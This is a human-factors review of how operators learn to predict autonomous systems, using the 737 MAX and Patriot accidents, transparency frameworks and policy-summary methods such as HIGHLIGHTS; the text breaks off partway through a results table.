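# Training operators to predict autonomous systems: machine decision criteria, transparency and the effects of experience

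## Why operators need to know how the machine decides

Training operators to predict autonomous systems is a branch of human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. Autonomous systems, such as uncrewed vehicles that pick their own routes or software agents that work through long tasks, select their own actions in situations their designers did not script individually. Operators supervise these systems, direct them or work beside them, so they need to anticipate what the systems will do. The training centres on a system's decision criteria, which are the goals, thresholds, weights, learned tendencies and limits that determine which action it selects. Operators who know these criteria can work out what the system will do in a new situation, whereas those who have only watched it have to rely on the new situation resembling earlier ones.

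An operator repeatedly asks what the machine is doing, why it is doing that and what it will do next. A glance at a screen often shows what it is doing. Predicting its next action is harder and matters more, because operators can't prevent an action they didn't foresee. Memory may be enough to predict it in a familiar situation, but in an unfamiliar one the operator needs to know why the machine is acting as it is.

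People answer these questions from their mental model of the system, the understanding of how it works that they use to explain and predict what it does. The model needn't be complete or technical. Most drivers, for example, have an adequate model of a satnav. They understand that it looks for a quick route and recalculates after a missed turn.

Situation awareness concerns the present moment. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the US Army's human-factors work on its main air-defence missile, gives the generally accepted definition: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. A good mental model does not guarantee good awareness, or the reverse. An operator who has an excellent model will still have poor awareness after looking away for a minute, and someone can follow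 every symbol on the display and may still have no idea what produces them.

Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, use a definition of trust from organisational psychology: a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions with little ability to monitor them. They distinguish the person's trust from the machine's trustworthiness. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people rely on the machine when they shouldn't, and too little leads to disuse, where they don't use a reliable machine. A system can deserve nearly complete trust on a clear road and almost none in fog, so an operator with one fixed level of trust will misjudge it in some conditions.

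Shared understanding is agreement between operator and system, or among operators, about the situation, the goal, and who will do what next. With a machine, this means that the plan in the operator's head matches the plan in the software.

### A route example

Suppose an uncrewed vehicle picks the route with the lowest cost, where

cost = travel minutes + 4 × minutes on rough ground.

Today it has two routes to choose from.

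| Route | Travel minutes | Of which rough | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 20 + 4 × 5 = 40 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 30 + 4 × 1 = 34 |

The vehicle takes B. An observer who watches this every morning for a month concludes that the vehicle chooses smooth ground, and its choice fits that conclusion every morning.

Then roadworks slow route B down. The observer, going by memory, still expects the vehicle to take B. Someone who knows the rule can work out when it will switch. B has one rough minute, so its total is its travel time plus 4, which exceeds A's total of 40 once B takes more than 36 minutes. The vehicle still takes B at 35 minutes, but at 37 it takes A, the rough route, for the first time.

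The observer's conclusion was incomplete because it left out how the vehicle weighs rough road against travel time. Route B avoids four rough minutes, and the vehicle counts each one as four minutes of travel, so it will accept a detour of up to 16 minutes to avoid them.

Watching another two hundred identical mornings would not have revealed the weight on rough ground either. If that weight is w, the vehicle takes B whenever 20 + 5w is greater than 30 + w, which means whenever w is above 2.5. Weights of 3, 4 and 400 all fit the month of observations, as does a rule of always taking the smoothest route. These rules make the same prediction every ordinary morning but very different ones when the roadworks start. With a weight of 3 the vehicle switches once B takes more than 32 minutes, while with a weight of 400 it stays on B until the trip takes 27 hours.

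Predicting from memory takes little effort and works well when situations repeat, as they usually do. Knowing the machine's decision rule also has a limit, because the machine applies it to what it has registered, which may differ from what is actually there. If the vehicle's map lists a flooded track as smooth road, an operator who knows the rule will still predict wrongly unless they also know what is on the map. Both accident histories below involve a bad input of this kind.

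In both cases, the machine followed fixed, written criteria that the organisation could have explained to the people who needed them. That makes these cases easier than those involving an autonomous system in Lyons and colleagues' more demanding sense, one that responds to situations its designers did not anticipate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. It moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down when the measured angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) is too high, a sign that the aircraft may be close to a stall. The original version acted on a single sensor's reading. Boeing's internal requirements sheet summarised the criteria fairly well in its title, "Flaps Up High Alpha Stabilizer Trim", where "alpha" means angle of attack.

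On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 21 degrees higher than its right. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes what followed. Just after lift-off, a stall warning began to shake the captain's control column, and several other messages appeared. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up, MCAS pushed again, and he trimmed again. Then he handed control to the first officer without describing what he had been doing. In one eight-second activation, MCAS moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer restored 0.2 units. Near the end, the force on the control column reached 103 pounds. All 189 people on board died.

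The crew had never heard of MCAS. KNKT found nothing about it in their manuals or training, and no procedure for dealing with an erroneous angle of attack. They could feel what the aircraft was doing but had no way to find out why, so they had no good basis for predicting what it would do next. A pilot who knew the system's criteria could have reasoned that the nose-down push would keep returning for as long as the flaps stayed up and the sensor reading stayed wrong.

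Not knowing that MCAS existed doesn't explain all of the crash. The best evidence is the previous evening's flight, when the same aircraft had the same fault, MCAS activated, and the crew still landed safely. Their manuals didn't mention MCAS either, but they had talked with an engineer about the aircraft's recent problems, which KNKT thinks may have helped them identify the trouble quickly.

The accident crew had a good deal else against them:

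- The sensor was wrong. An engineer had replaced it the day before, and KNKT could not establish that the installation test had succeeded.
- A message that should appear when the two sensors disagree did not work on aircraft without an optional indicator, and this aircraft had no such indicator.
- The crew did not discuss the faults from earlier flights before they took off. Lion Air should have grounded the jet over those faults, according to the investigators' findings as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*.
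- Air traffic control gave them eight heading changes after they had reported a flight-control problem. They had not declared an emergency.
- The two pilots worked on separate tasks and barely talked. In KNKT's judgement they had no shared mental model of the situation.

The silence between the pilots has something to do with the silence in the manuals, though. The captain was coping by feel. It's hard to brief a colleague on a function that has no name and that you don't know is there. (He could still have told him to keep trimming up, and KNKT could not determine why he didn't.)

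People at Boeing had asked the right questions years earlier. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a 2015 email in which an engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed MCAS undoing his trim inputs, and participants in a review meeting decided that the problem needed no redesign. Boeing assumed that crews would treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault pilots train for, and respond within four seconds. But in simulator sessions in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic".

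That simulator result suggests that one paragraph in the manual may not be enough to save the aircraft. If a test pilot needs ten seconds, an airline pilot who read about the function once, two years ago, may need longer when alarms are going off. The Boeing engineer who wrote up the sessions asked whether training and knowledge of the system would make pilots quick enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some of them would not recognise the fault in time.

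A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after bad sensor data again activated MCAS. KNKT's finding about the manuals applies only to the Lion Air crew. Boeing had already sent airlines a bulletin in response to the first crash, so the Ethiopian accident is a less clear example of an uninformed crew.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose software labels the objects its radar tracks. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq it was used to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. On 22 March a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly, got no friendly reply, and fired. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending to its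 base, and both men aboard died. In a separate incident, Patriot's software labelled a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot unit shot it down, killing the pilot.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains how the system produced the symbol. The software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had.

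The board remarked that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An operator who knows that the symbol means "this track currently has a missile-like profile and isn't answering" can predict that the classification might change, and would naturally consider waiting a few seconds. Waiting would seem reckless to an operator who takes the symbol as a sighting of a missile.

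The British board found that the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had covered generic threats but not false alarms. It did not find that the crew were ignorant of the system's criteria. Hawley makes that case about Patriot users as a community. A series of operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but this information was never included in operator training, and users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, which seems unlikely if operators believed those errors were impossible. Nobody checked the assumption in testing.

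The belief was more dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Criteria loose enough to identify every missile will also misclassify an occasional aircraft, and with so many friendly flights, those errors add up. US Patriot units fired on eleven targets, two of which were friendly.

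Other failures also contributed to the shootdown, some more directly than any gap in the Patriot crew's knowledge. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault its crew didn't know about, and the British board concluded that a working encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command also blamed the transponder and cleared the Patriot crew of negligence. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew saw only a small part of the air picture. The rules of engagement were too weak to protect a misidentified aircraft, and the planners of the return routes hadn't allowed for the batteries' positions. Caplin (2004), the British minister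 who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

Lack of understanding therefore explains one step in the chain of events, when two people decided to believe the label. The sources disagree about how long the crew had to make that decision. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. An operator who understood the criteria could have used a minute to watch the track develop or try to radio the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds that understanding would help only if long practice had made it immediate. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the officers' situation-awareness skills atrophy.

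### Transparency and scenario training

In both histories, someone in the organisation knew about the weakness but the operators didn't. Testers had watched Patriot mislabel tracks, and Boeing engineers had worried about the single sensor. Lyons, Clark, Wagner and Schuelke discuss this gap between a system's designers, testers and users in their 2017 article. They start with how engineers traditionally certify safety-critical software, which is by requiring it to give the same output for the same input every time and by testing each component. This approach stops working for systems that learn and make their own decisions, because nobody can test every situation such a system might meet. Some risk always remains, so somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

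They propose a two-part approach. The first part is transparency, in which the system and its makers communicate what the system is for, how it works and where its limits lie, so that people can verify its trustworthiness. Lyons and colleagues list what to disclose, from the system's goals to its division of labour with the operator. Operators and the system then go through varied and increasingly difficult scenarios together, which validates the operators' trust by checking that it holds up across different conditions.

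Practice and disclosure each fail on their own in fairly predictable ways. A trainee who practices without being told the machine's rule is like the observer in the route example, collecting trips that fit a dozen different rules. Without the rule, the instructor can't tell which scenarios are worth running either. Someone who knew the formula would set route B at 35 minutes and then at 37, and would learn more from those two runs than from a month of ordinary mornings.

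If operators are told the machine's rule but never practice with it, nobody has checked that the machine follows that rule. Suppose the operator's prediction is wrong, and the vehicle abandons route B once it takes more than 33 minutes. Then either the real weight on rough ground is 3.25, or the vehicle measures roughness differently from the people who wrote the manual. Operators also learn little from a stated goal about what the machine will do when goals conflict. Lyons and colleagues argue that trainees see the limits of a machine's intentions most clearly by watching it under difficult conditions, such as conflicting goals. They add that too much analytic detail can overwhelm an operator during a demanding task or confuse a novice, so they would teach most of it in training, before anyone depends on the machine.

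Operators also need more than explanations because explanations alone can change how much they trust a machine. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which a robot made navigation errors while guiding people through a virtual building, then offered to lead them out in an emergency. An apology or explanation straight after the errors had no effect. The same words just before people chose whether to follow the robot restored their trust completely, though the robot had not become any better at finding its way. If well-timed words can do this, an operator's confidence after a good briefing is poor evidence that the confidence is justified, and somebody has to test it against the machine's behaviour.

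All this is a proposal. Lyons and colleagues cite studies that support parts of it, such as evidence that explaining why a tool may fail affects how well people calibrate their trust, but they report no trial of the two halves together. The accidents are consistent with the idea that missing knowledge does harm, but they don't show how much harm better knowledge would have prevented.

These cases also give some support to a rival view, that the money should go into improving the machine. The British board wanted tighter classification criteria, and the Indonesian investigators called for a redesign of MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which examined the 737 MAX flights, pointed to the principle that designers should limit the consequences of human error. Hawley warns from inside the Army that for years people dismissed Patriot's human-performance problems as training issues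 that could be fixed later, and that most were never fixed. Training operators to predict a system with bad criteria is a poor substitute for fixing the criteria. But nobody can fix every criterion in advance for every situation, so operators still have to be able to foresee the effects of the flaws that remain.

The two-fold approach also assumes that someone can state the machine's decision criteria. Someone could do so for MCAS and Patriot, but this is much less certain for software that learns its behaviour. Lyons and colleagues concede that the most promising methods, including neural networks, are the hardest for people to understand.

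## Finding out what the decision criteria are

An organisation needs something to show on its displays and teach its operators, even when nobody can state a machine's decision criteria outright. It can develop this material in three steps: list the operator's decisions that depend on what the machine does next, find the criteria behind those machine actions, and discard any criteria that wouldn't change an operator's prediction.

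Starting with the operator's decisions limits the testing needed to find the criteria. Nobody can test an advanced system in every situation it might meet, but an operator may have only a dozen decisions that depend on it.

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) breaks a search-and-rescue mission into steps that could start such a list. The robot locates the emergency, plans a route, travels there, searches, checks victims for life signs, notifies the emergency services and returns to base. Suppose the robot is a drone that has hovered over one spot for two minutes. The operator can leave it alone, recall it or send people on foot. The right choice depends on whether the drone is about to report a victim, move on or go home, so the question of which it will do belongs on the list.

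In step two, the engineers might explain that the drone hovers until its life-sign detector reaches a set confidence or three minutes have passed, and that it goes home at 25% battery whatever it is doing. Step three is to ask, for each criterion, whether a different value would lead the operator to expect a different action in a situation that could come up. The battery rule passes this test. A rule for choosing between two landing spots a metre apart fails it, so the operator doesn't need to learn that rule. It is a mistake to cut a criterion because it rarely applies. Few pilots would ever have encountered MCAS in action, so a filter based on frequency would have removed it.

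### Four kinds of system

The difficulty of step two depends on where the machine's criteria came from.

When a system follows fixed rules and thresholds, its design documents give nearly all of its decision criteria. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report for the US Defense Department, give the example of anti-lock brakes, which compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold. Tests are still needed to establish how the sensor behaves in practice and whether the installed software matches the document. Someone also has to translate the rule into terms an operator would recognise. For example, Tesla's driver assistance, as Sparrow and colleagues described it in 2018, ignored radar returns from stationary objects because reacting to all of them would have caused constant needless stops, so the driver had to avoid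 anything parked in the road. In two accidents a Tesla in this mode had hit a stationary fire engine at 60 mph, though the official investigations were still open when they wrote. An engineer would call this a setting that limits false alarms, but a driver needs to be told that the car may not brake for a parked vehicle.

The vehicle chose between routes A and B using a weighted cost function, which selects the option with the lowest weighted total. The documents supply the quantities and the weights, but they are less likely to supply the points at which the choice switches, so somebody has to calculate those. If the supplier won't disclose a weight, testers can offer the machine two options and make the one it prefers steadily worse until it switches to the other. The two costs are equal at that point, so each switch gives one equation, enough to solve for one unknown weight. Solving for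 three unknown weights requires at least three switches, in situations different enough that the equations don't repeat each other.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a similar but automated method. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as extracting a reward function that matches the agent's observed behaviour. If the agent's decision never changes in the recordings, many different reward functions will fit them.

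A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions that software acquires through training, often by trial and error guided by a reward. The documents describe the reward, the training conditions, the sensors and any hard limits engineers have placed around the policy. They don't describe what the policy learned to do, and the reward can be a poor guide to that. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, trained two agents to unlock a door in a simple grid world in as few steps as possible. One agent could see a wide area in front of it, and the other could see only a three-by-three patch of squares. The agent with the wide view took about 20 steps on average and succeeded in 93% of runs, while the one with the narrow view took 44 steps and succeeded in 77%. Someone who knew only the goal would have predicted the same behaviour from both.

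Training records also suggest where to look for failures. Sparrow and colleagues describe an image classifier whose training pictures of cats showed only house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly with cougars, even though its design and code contain no error.

A language model's decision criteria are harder to find out than its written instructions suggest. The organisation can read the instructions, the list of tools the model may use and the permissions that the surrounding software enforces. Operators can rely on a spending cap in that software because it is a fixed rule, but an instruction to keep spending low doesn't specify how low is enough, or what the model will do when the cheap option misses a deadline set by another instruction. Testers have to construct situations that the instructions don't cover or where they conflict, and repeat each one several times and in several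 wordings, because the same model can respond differently to the same request. They can also ask the model what it would do. The answer is a useful hypothesis, but it is still model output and needs testing.

Real products mix these kinds. The drone might combine a learned detector with a cost-based route planner and a fixed battery rule, so it helps to note, beside each action on the list, which part of the software selects it.

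### Choosing which situations to examine

The decision criteria of learned policies take the most work to find out. Watching the machine run is mostly a waste of time, since a self-driving car, for example, may spend an hour in a traffic jam. The algorithm in *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) instead picks out the moments when the agent's choice of action matters most.

It relies on the agent's Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the agent's own estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterwards. The importance of a state *s* is the gap between the best and the worst available action:

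I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

At a city junction where the best turn is worth 50 and the worst 47, importance is 3. At a motorway exit where leaving is worth 50 and staying on is worth 20, it is 30. The algorithm then works as follows, with the settings from the study in brackets:

1. Run the agent in simulation (50 games) and compute the importance of every state it reaches.
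2. Keep a short list of the most important states (five). When a more important one turns up, it replaces the least important on the list.
3. Save a clip around each state (40 steps, ten of them after the key moment), because a single frame means little without the lead-up.
4. After choosing a state, skip ahead (50 steps) before considering another, so that the clips don't overlap.

The five most important states may all look alike, so a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important but different state can then stay on the list.

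Amir and Amir tested the clips on people with three Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty online participants watched clips of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically clear only when participants compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were three times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and five times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the diverse version. Participants also did better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents.

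Well-chosen clips help people judge which agent is better. But participants in these experiments never had to predict what an agent would do next, and an operator who correctly picks the better of two drones may still not know when it will turn for home. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to how well they chose. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones but were no more confident.

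Amir and Amir acknowledge weaknesses in the importance formula. It counts the worst action even if the agent would never choose it. If a driver's options are worth 50, 49 and −100, the last being to drive off a bridge, importance comes to 150, although the real choice is between 50 and 49. A more serious problem for operators is that the Q-values come from the agent. If the agent is poorly trained, its Q-values may not reflect the danger of a situation, and the list will then omit a situation the operator needs to see.

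One remedy is to compare the machine's list with a person's, as *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) does for critical states, the situations where taking the right action matters a great deal. The machine's policy may miss a state that people regard as critical, or treat a harmless one as critical. It may also flag the right state but choose the wrong action there. In the video game Pong, for instance, the policy's list might omit every state in which the paddle has to move up at once. The paper's hypothesis is that people who see this gap will take control when a ball requires that move. An organisation writing training material could consider including a warning about each gap.

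Other researchers have found further problems with showing only the most important moments:

- These measures favour extreme behaviour, according to an earlier survey with the same main title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That suits high-stakes work, but a viewer could take a rare emergency for a normal day. Amir and Amir suggest conveying how likely each situation is.
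- Two agents may act alike at the obvious turning points and differ everywhere else. *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that their highlights can then look similar even if one agent is far more capable, and summarises the states where the two disagree. This would also suit a comparison of old and new versions of the same machine.
- Viewers sometimes can't tell which part of a clip they are supposed to notice, as *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports.

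Viewers of clips also have to guess why the agent acted as it did. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines clips with a breakdown of the expected reward into components. For the drone these might be victims found and battery spent, and a viewer could see which one determined the choice. Testers can also start from an action, using a method described in the 2025 survey. They generate states in which the agent rates that action highly, then check whether it makes sense there. If the drone rates "return to base" highly when it has a full battery and is above a victim, testers should investigate the reason.

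All this requires access to the machine's internal values. An organisation that buys its systems would have to ask for that access in the contract, since it can't compute importance from a video.

### Putting the behaviour into words

Viewers have to interpret clips themselves, and may disagree about what they show. The most recent successor to HIGHLIGHTS uses a language model to write the interpretation. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2025 paper on the door-unlocking agents. A program turns each observation and action into a plain sentence, such as "the agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left". A language model reads the log of many runs and writes several candidate summaries of the agent's strategy. Another program measures how far each candidate is from the average of all the candidates and picks one at an intermediate distance,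 because those near the average tend to be vague and those far from it tend to dwell on details.

In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred these summaries to demonstration-based ones. Participants were also at least as good at identifying which policy a summary described when they used these summaries. The summaries largely agreed with ones that experts had written. The study used agents in small game worlds, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the summaries. Newer models have since surpassed it and would probably write better prose.

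The preference figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because people can prefer a fluent account that is wrong. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may produce a plausible description that doesn't reflect the policy. Picking a typical candidate protects against a one-off invention but not against a mistake that most of the candidates share. The summary also can't include anything the captioning program left out, so if the captions omit the wind, it won't mention that the drone avoids gusts. Asking people to identify a policy is a better test than asking which account they prefer, although telling a purposeful agent from a random one takes much less understanding than predicting an agent's next move.

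Operators can often manage without an account of the machine's whole strategy if they know when it fails, and a few simple rules may cover that. To find such rules, testers run the machine under many conditions, record the conditions and outcome of each run, and look for a small number of conditions that separate the failures from the successes.

Suppose the drone flies 400 test searches and misses the victim in 40 of them. Thirty of the misses come from the 50 searches flown over trees at more than 80 metres, and the other 10 come from the remaining 350 searches. The tester can write that the drone misses the victim about 60% of the time when it flies over trees at more than 80 metres, and about 3% of the time otherwise. An operator can remember this rule and use it to decide when to send people on foot.

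More rules would account for some of those last ten misses, but nobody could remember the whole list. Admoni and colleagues argue that rules and decision trees often fail in complex environments, which is a fair objection to using them to describe an entire policy. But a rule about failures can be useful even if it leaves most of the machine's behaviour unexplained, as long as it is right about the region it covers.

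An apparent weakness needs to be checked on new flights, because a tester who tries fifty combinations of terrain, height and weather will find some that look bad by chance. If the miss rate over trees is 40% on 30 new flights, that is a better figure to teach operators than the one from the original tests.

### Catching a tidy explanation that is wrong

Clips, summaries and rules can all produce a neat explanation that doesn't match what the system computes. In the Pac-Man experiments, participants who saw only the opening clips did particularly badly at comparing the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest pair. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent took more risks early on. One participant wrote that its risky turns "will end his play", an explanation that fitted everything the participant had seen but supported choosing the wrong agent.

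Engineers can make the same mistake. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. Working from early news reports, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible explanations. The software might have classified the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged where on the road the pedestrian was. It might have calculated that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly and left the response to the driver. Each explanation could be stated clearly in a training manual, but each would lead an operator to expect different behavior from the vehicle on another dark road. Telling them apart requires a log of what the machine registered as well as what it did.

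For a basic check of the description, a tester sets aside some of the recorded runs before anyone starts writing, and the writers work from the rest. Someone who has seen neither the machine nor the recordings then reads the description and predicts what the machine will do in the situations set aside. The tester compares these predictions with what the machine did. If two readers make opposite predictions from the same sentence, the sentence needs rewriting, regardless of which reader is right.

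A description of the drone's decision criteria can score well overall even when its readers mispredict most of the cases that matter. Suppose the tester holds back 200 situations, 180 of them routine and 20 in which the drone's choice matters. Readers of the description predict 176 of the routine ones and 8 of the others correctly, for a total of 184, or 92%. Someone without the description who always answers "it will carry on with what it's doing" might get 178 and 2, or 90%. The description improves the score by only two percentage points, and its readers are still wrong in 12 of the 20 cases that matter. Testers should report the results for those cases separately.

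The choice of which runs to hold back also matters. A random sample will mostly repeat conditions the writers have already seen. Holding back a whole condition, such as every flight over snow, shows whether the description works in a condition the writers haven't seen. If two explanations both fit the recordings, the most informative test is a situation where they predict different actions, even if the testers have to stage it.

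How well a summary works also depends on who reads it. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* tested summaries on simulated readers that generalised in different ways. Some inferred the agent's rewards and planned from them, while others assumed it would do what it had done in similar states. Each reader reconstructed the policy best from summaries designed for its own way of generalising, and in a simple grid world no type of summary worked well for readers that generalised differently. The readers were computer models, so the result doesn't establish how people read, but it suggests that the person checking a description should resemble the operators who will use it, since an engineer may fill a gap correctly without noticing it.

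Once the writers have revised a description in response to a failed check, they need new held-back runs, because the old ones are no longer a fair test. Sometimes no description will pass for a particular region. Then the accurate thing to tell operators is that nobody can yet predict what the machine does there, so that they can keep it out or watch it more closely.

### Deciding what to disclose, and where

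The organisation now needs to sort its checked statements and see what is missing. Lyons offers six headings, which he calls models. The first four cover what the system should convey about itself and its surroundings, and the last two cover its awareness of the human. The examples below are mostly his.

| Model | Example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The robot can override a human order, under stated conditions | Class |
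| Task | The drone is hovering because it is checking for life signs | Display, once the operator has learned the sequence of steps in class |
| Analysis | The robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors | Class |
| Environment | The robot has climbed to avoid a threat, and its sensors work less well at that height | General limits in class, current conditions on the display |
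| Teamwork | The robot is navigating, and the operator approves any change of destination | Division of labour in class, any change to it on the display |
| Human state | The car takes control when it detects that the driver is too tired | The rule in class, a warning on the display |

The placements mostly follow Lyons's two papers. The simplest way to sort new items is to ask whether they change during a mission. A display that keeps repeating the machine's purpose wastes space, because the purpose stays the same throughout. The current task changes, so it can't be taught in advance and has to be displayed. Some items need both training and a display. For example, operators can make use of a message that the sensor network is down if they learned in class that the robot relies on ground sensors, but without that training they wouldn't know how the fault affects the robot.

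Lyons proposes these headings but reports no experiment comparing operators who had information under all six with operators who had fewer. The headings are useful in practice as a checklist, because engineers asked to explain a machine may well describe its analysis and forget to say whether the operator or the machine is supposed to be steering.

The 2017 article by Lyons and colleagues distinguishes what designers, testers and users each need under these headings. For the task model, the designer should be able to trace behaviour back to the code, the tester should see the system meet performance standards in varied scenarios, and the user should be able to anticipate its next action. A system can satisfy the designer and the tester and still surprise the user. Tracing behaviour to code also explains little about a learned policy, because its behaviour depends on numbers produced by training.

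That article leaves out the human-state model, which may be the hardest to teach. If a car takes over when its driver is drowsy, the driver's condition is one of the machine's decision criteria. Drivers can learn this rule in class, but a drowsy driver will have trouble noticing that it applies, so the car has to warn the driver before taking over.

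## Showing the criteria while the machine works

The search drone's battery reading changes by the minute, so operators have to read it from a screen. Much of the military research on what else the screen should show follows the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. In this research, an agent is the robot or software that makes the decisions.

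The model divides the information a display can show into three levels. Level 1 covers the machine's state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasons for what it is doing, including the constraints it has taken into account. Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, its likelihood and the uncertainty of the forecast. If the drone has been hovering over one spot for two minutes, for example, Level 1 would include the fact that it is hovering, Level 2 the reason, and Level 3 what is likely to happen next.

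| Level | What the display might read |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Checking for life signs. Next: search the east field. |
| 2. Reasoning and constraints | Detector 60% sure; reports a victim at 80%, moves on after 3 minutes. Battery 41%; goes home at 25%. |
| 3. Outcomes and uncertainty | Will leave this spot within 50 seconds. Will head home at 14:20, or as early as 14:14 if the wind picks up. |

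The decision criteria appear at level 2. An operator who has only the other two lines can read the drone's next move off the screen without understanding it, but only until the plan changes. Suppose the operator wants to send the drone to a distant field, a flight that will use 10 points of battery. The forecast of 14:20 no longer applies, but the operator can use the level 2 figures to work out that the drone will arrive with 31% and, if it keeps using a point a minute, search for six minutes before it turns back.

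Chen and colleagues took the three levels from the standard account of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending, projecting), where each level builds on the one below, but they don't think a display has to show all three. They suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. That would remove the criteria from the screen, and an operator who hadn't learned them elsewhere couldn't check the forecast. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, pointed out that nobody had tested the suggestion.

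Operators can take in some decision criteria faster from pictures than from words. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell for controlling several vehicles. A vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it can reach the target, and fainter if it is poorly equipped for the job, so the operator can see at a glance why the software passed over the nearest vehicle. If a vehicle loses contact, a red cross marks the place, and dashed lines show where it was heading and where its programming will take it instead. This is a good use of screen space because the operator can no longer watch the vehicle and has to predict what it will do.

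Uncertainty is harder to show. Chen and colleagues found the research "anything but clear" about the best method. They suggest giving ranges instead of bare probabilities, and describing outcomes as chances of success, because people facing a loss tend to gamble to avoid it. But describing outcomes this way can obscure differences in risk. In their own example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the odds of success go from 19:1 to 99:1. Lost missions fall from five in a hundred to one, which an operator choosing between two plans would probably want to know.

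### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Many of these machines recommend a plan and leave the decision to the operator. Chen and colleagues divide the results by whether the recommendation was right and whether the operator accepted it. The two rates that matter are how often operators accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. A good score on one can hide a bad score on the other, since an operator who accepts every recommendation will accept all the wrong advice along with the right.

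Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, varied the display in a task of this kind. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Each participant used three displays. The first gave only the plans. The second added the reasons for preferring Plan A, such as speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges showed how much each factor counted. The third added what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The results below come from Bhaskara's review; the first row is calculated from the gains it reports.

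| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
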